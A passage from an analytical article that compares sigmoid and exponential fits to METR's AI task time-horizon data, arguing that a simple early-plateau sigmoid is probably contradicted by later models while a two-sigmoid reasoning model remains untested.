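Here $d$ is the release date, $\gamma$ is the ceiling, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ set the speed and timing of the rise. METR had earlier reported that a sigmoid would reach its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, only in the distant future. Ge and colleagues estimated that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

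Their sigmoid fitted the horizons with a typical error about 3.5 times smaller than that of METR's exponential. But the comparison is biased towards the sigmoid, because it has three parameters rather than two and the researchers measured both curves' errors on the data used to fit them. More importantly, they minimised errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimises errors in its logarithm.

Suppose a curve predicts 8 minutes for a model with a horizon of 4 minutes, and 200 minutes for a model with a horizon of 160. In a fit to raw horizons, the second error counts 100 times as much as the first. In a fit to logarithms, the first counts about 10 times as much as the second. A fit to raw horizons therefore follows the last few models closely and gives almost no weight to those from 2019 to 2023, which in effect narrows the window to the end of the data. It is also much more likely to fit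 the middle of a sigmoid to a short run of roughly equal gains. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

Later models provide a better test. A sigmoid of this kind is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling is twice the fitted horizon for June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later, and METR's January table gave it a horizon of 214 minutes. A curve that passes near that value must have a ceiling of about 7 hours or less. (The paper used an earlier set of 170 tasks, so the two sets of horizons are not exactly comparable.)

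Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours is well above this ceiling, but the interval is wide and its horizon on private tasks is only just above 7 hours. Mythos Preview is harder to reconcile with a plateau, because METR put its horizon at 16 hours or more in May 2026. So the simple sigmoid has probably failed, within months of its publication. The slowest of METR's exponentials also underpredicted both models, so the models' results are better evidence against an early plateau than for any particular doubling time.

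Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which these results do not refute. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two abilities:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big),$$

where $b$ is the ability of the base model and $r$ is the ability added by training it to reason step by step. Each follows its own sigmoid. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

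Multiplying sigmoids can produce a long period of growth that looks exponential. If $k$ sigmoids all rise at the same exponential rate at first, their product initially grows at $k$ times that rate. As each one levels off, the product's growth rate falls by $1/k$ of its original value, until growth stops. On this view, reasoning arrived in time to replace the slowing gains from larger base models, and horizons will level off unless another breakthrough arrives. The paper leaves open whether to expect one.

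When fitted, this model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then starts to level off. General capability scores track the logarithm of the time horizon, so a steadily rising ECI is evidence against a plateau. But GPT-6 Astra's score came only two months after the two forecasts diverge, so it provides little evidence about which is right.

The direct test would be to measure the horizons of models released in late 2026 and 2027. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Mythos Preview had already reached that limit before the two forecasts diverged. Until METR has enough longer tasks, its charts cannot show a plateau above 16 hours.
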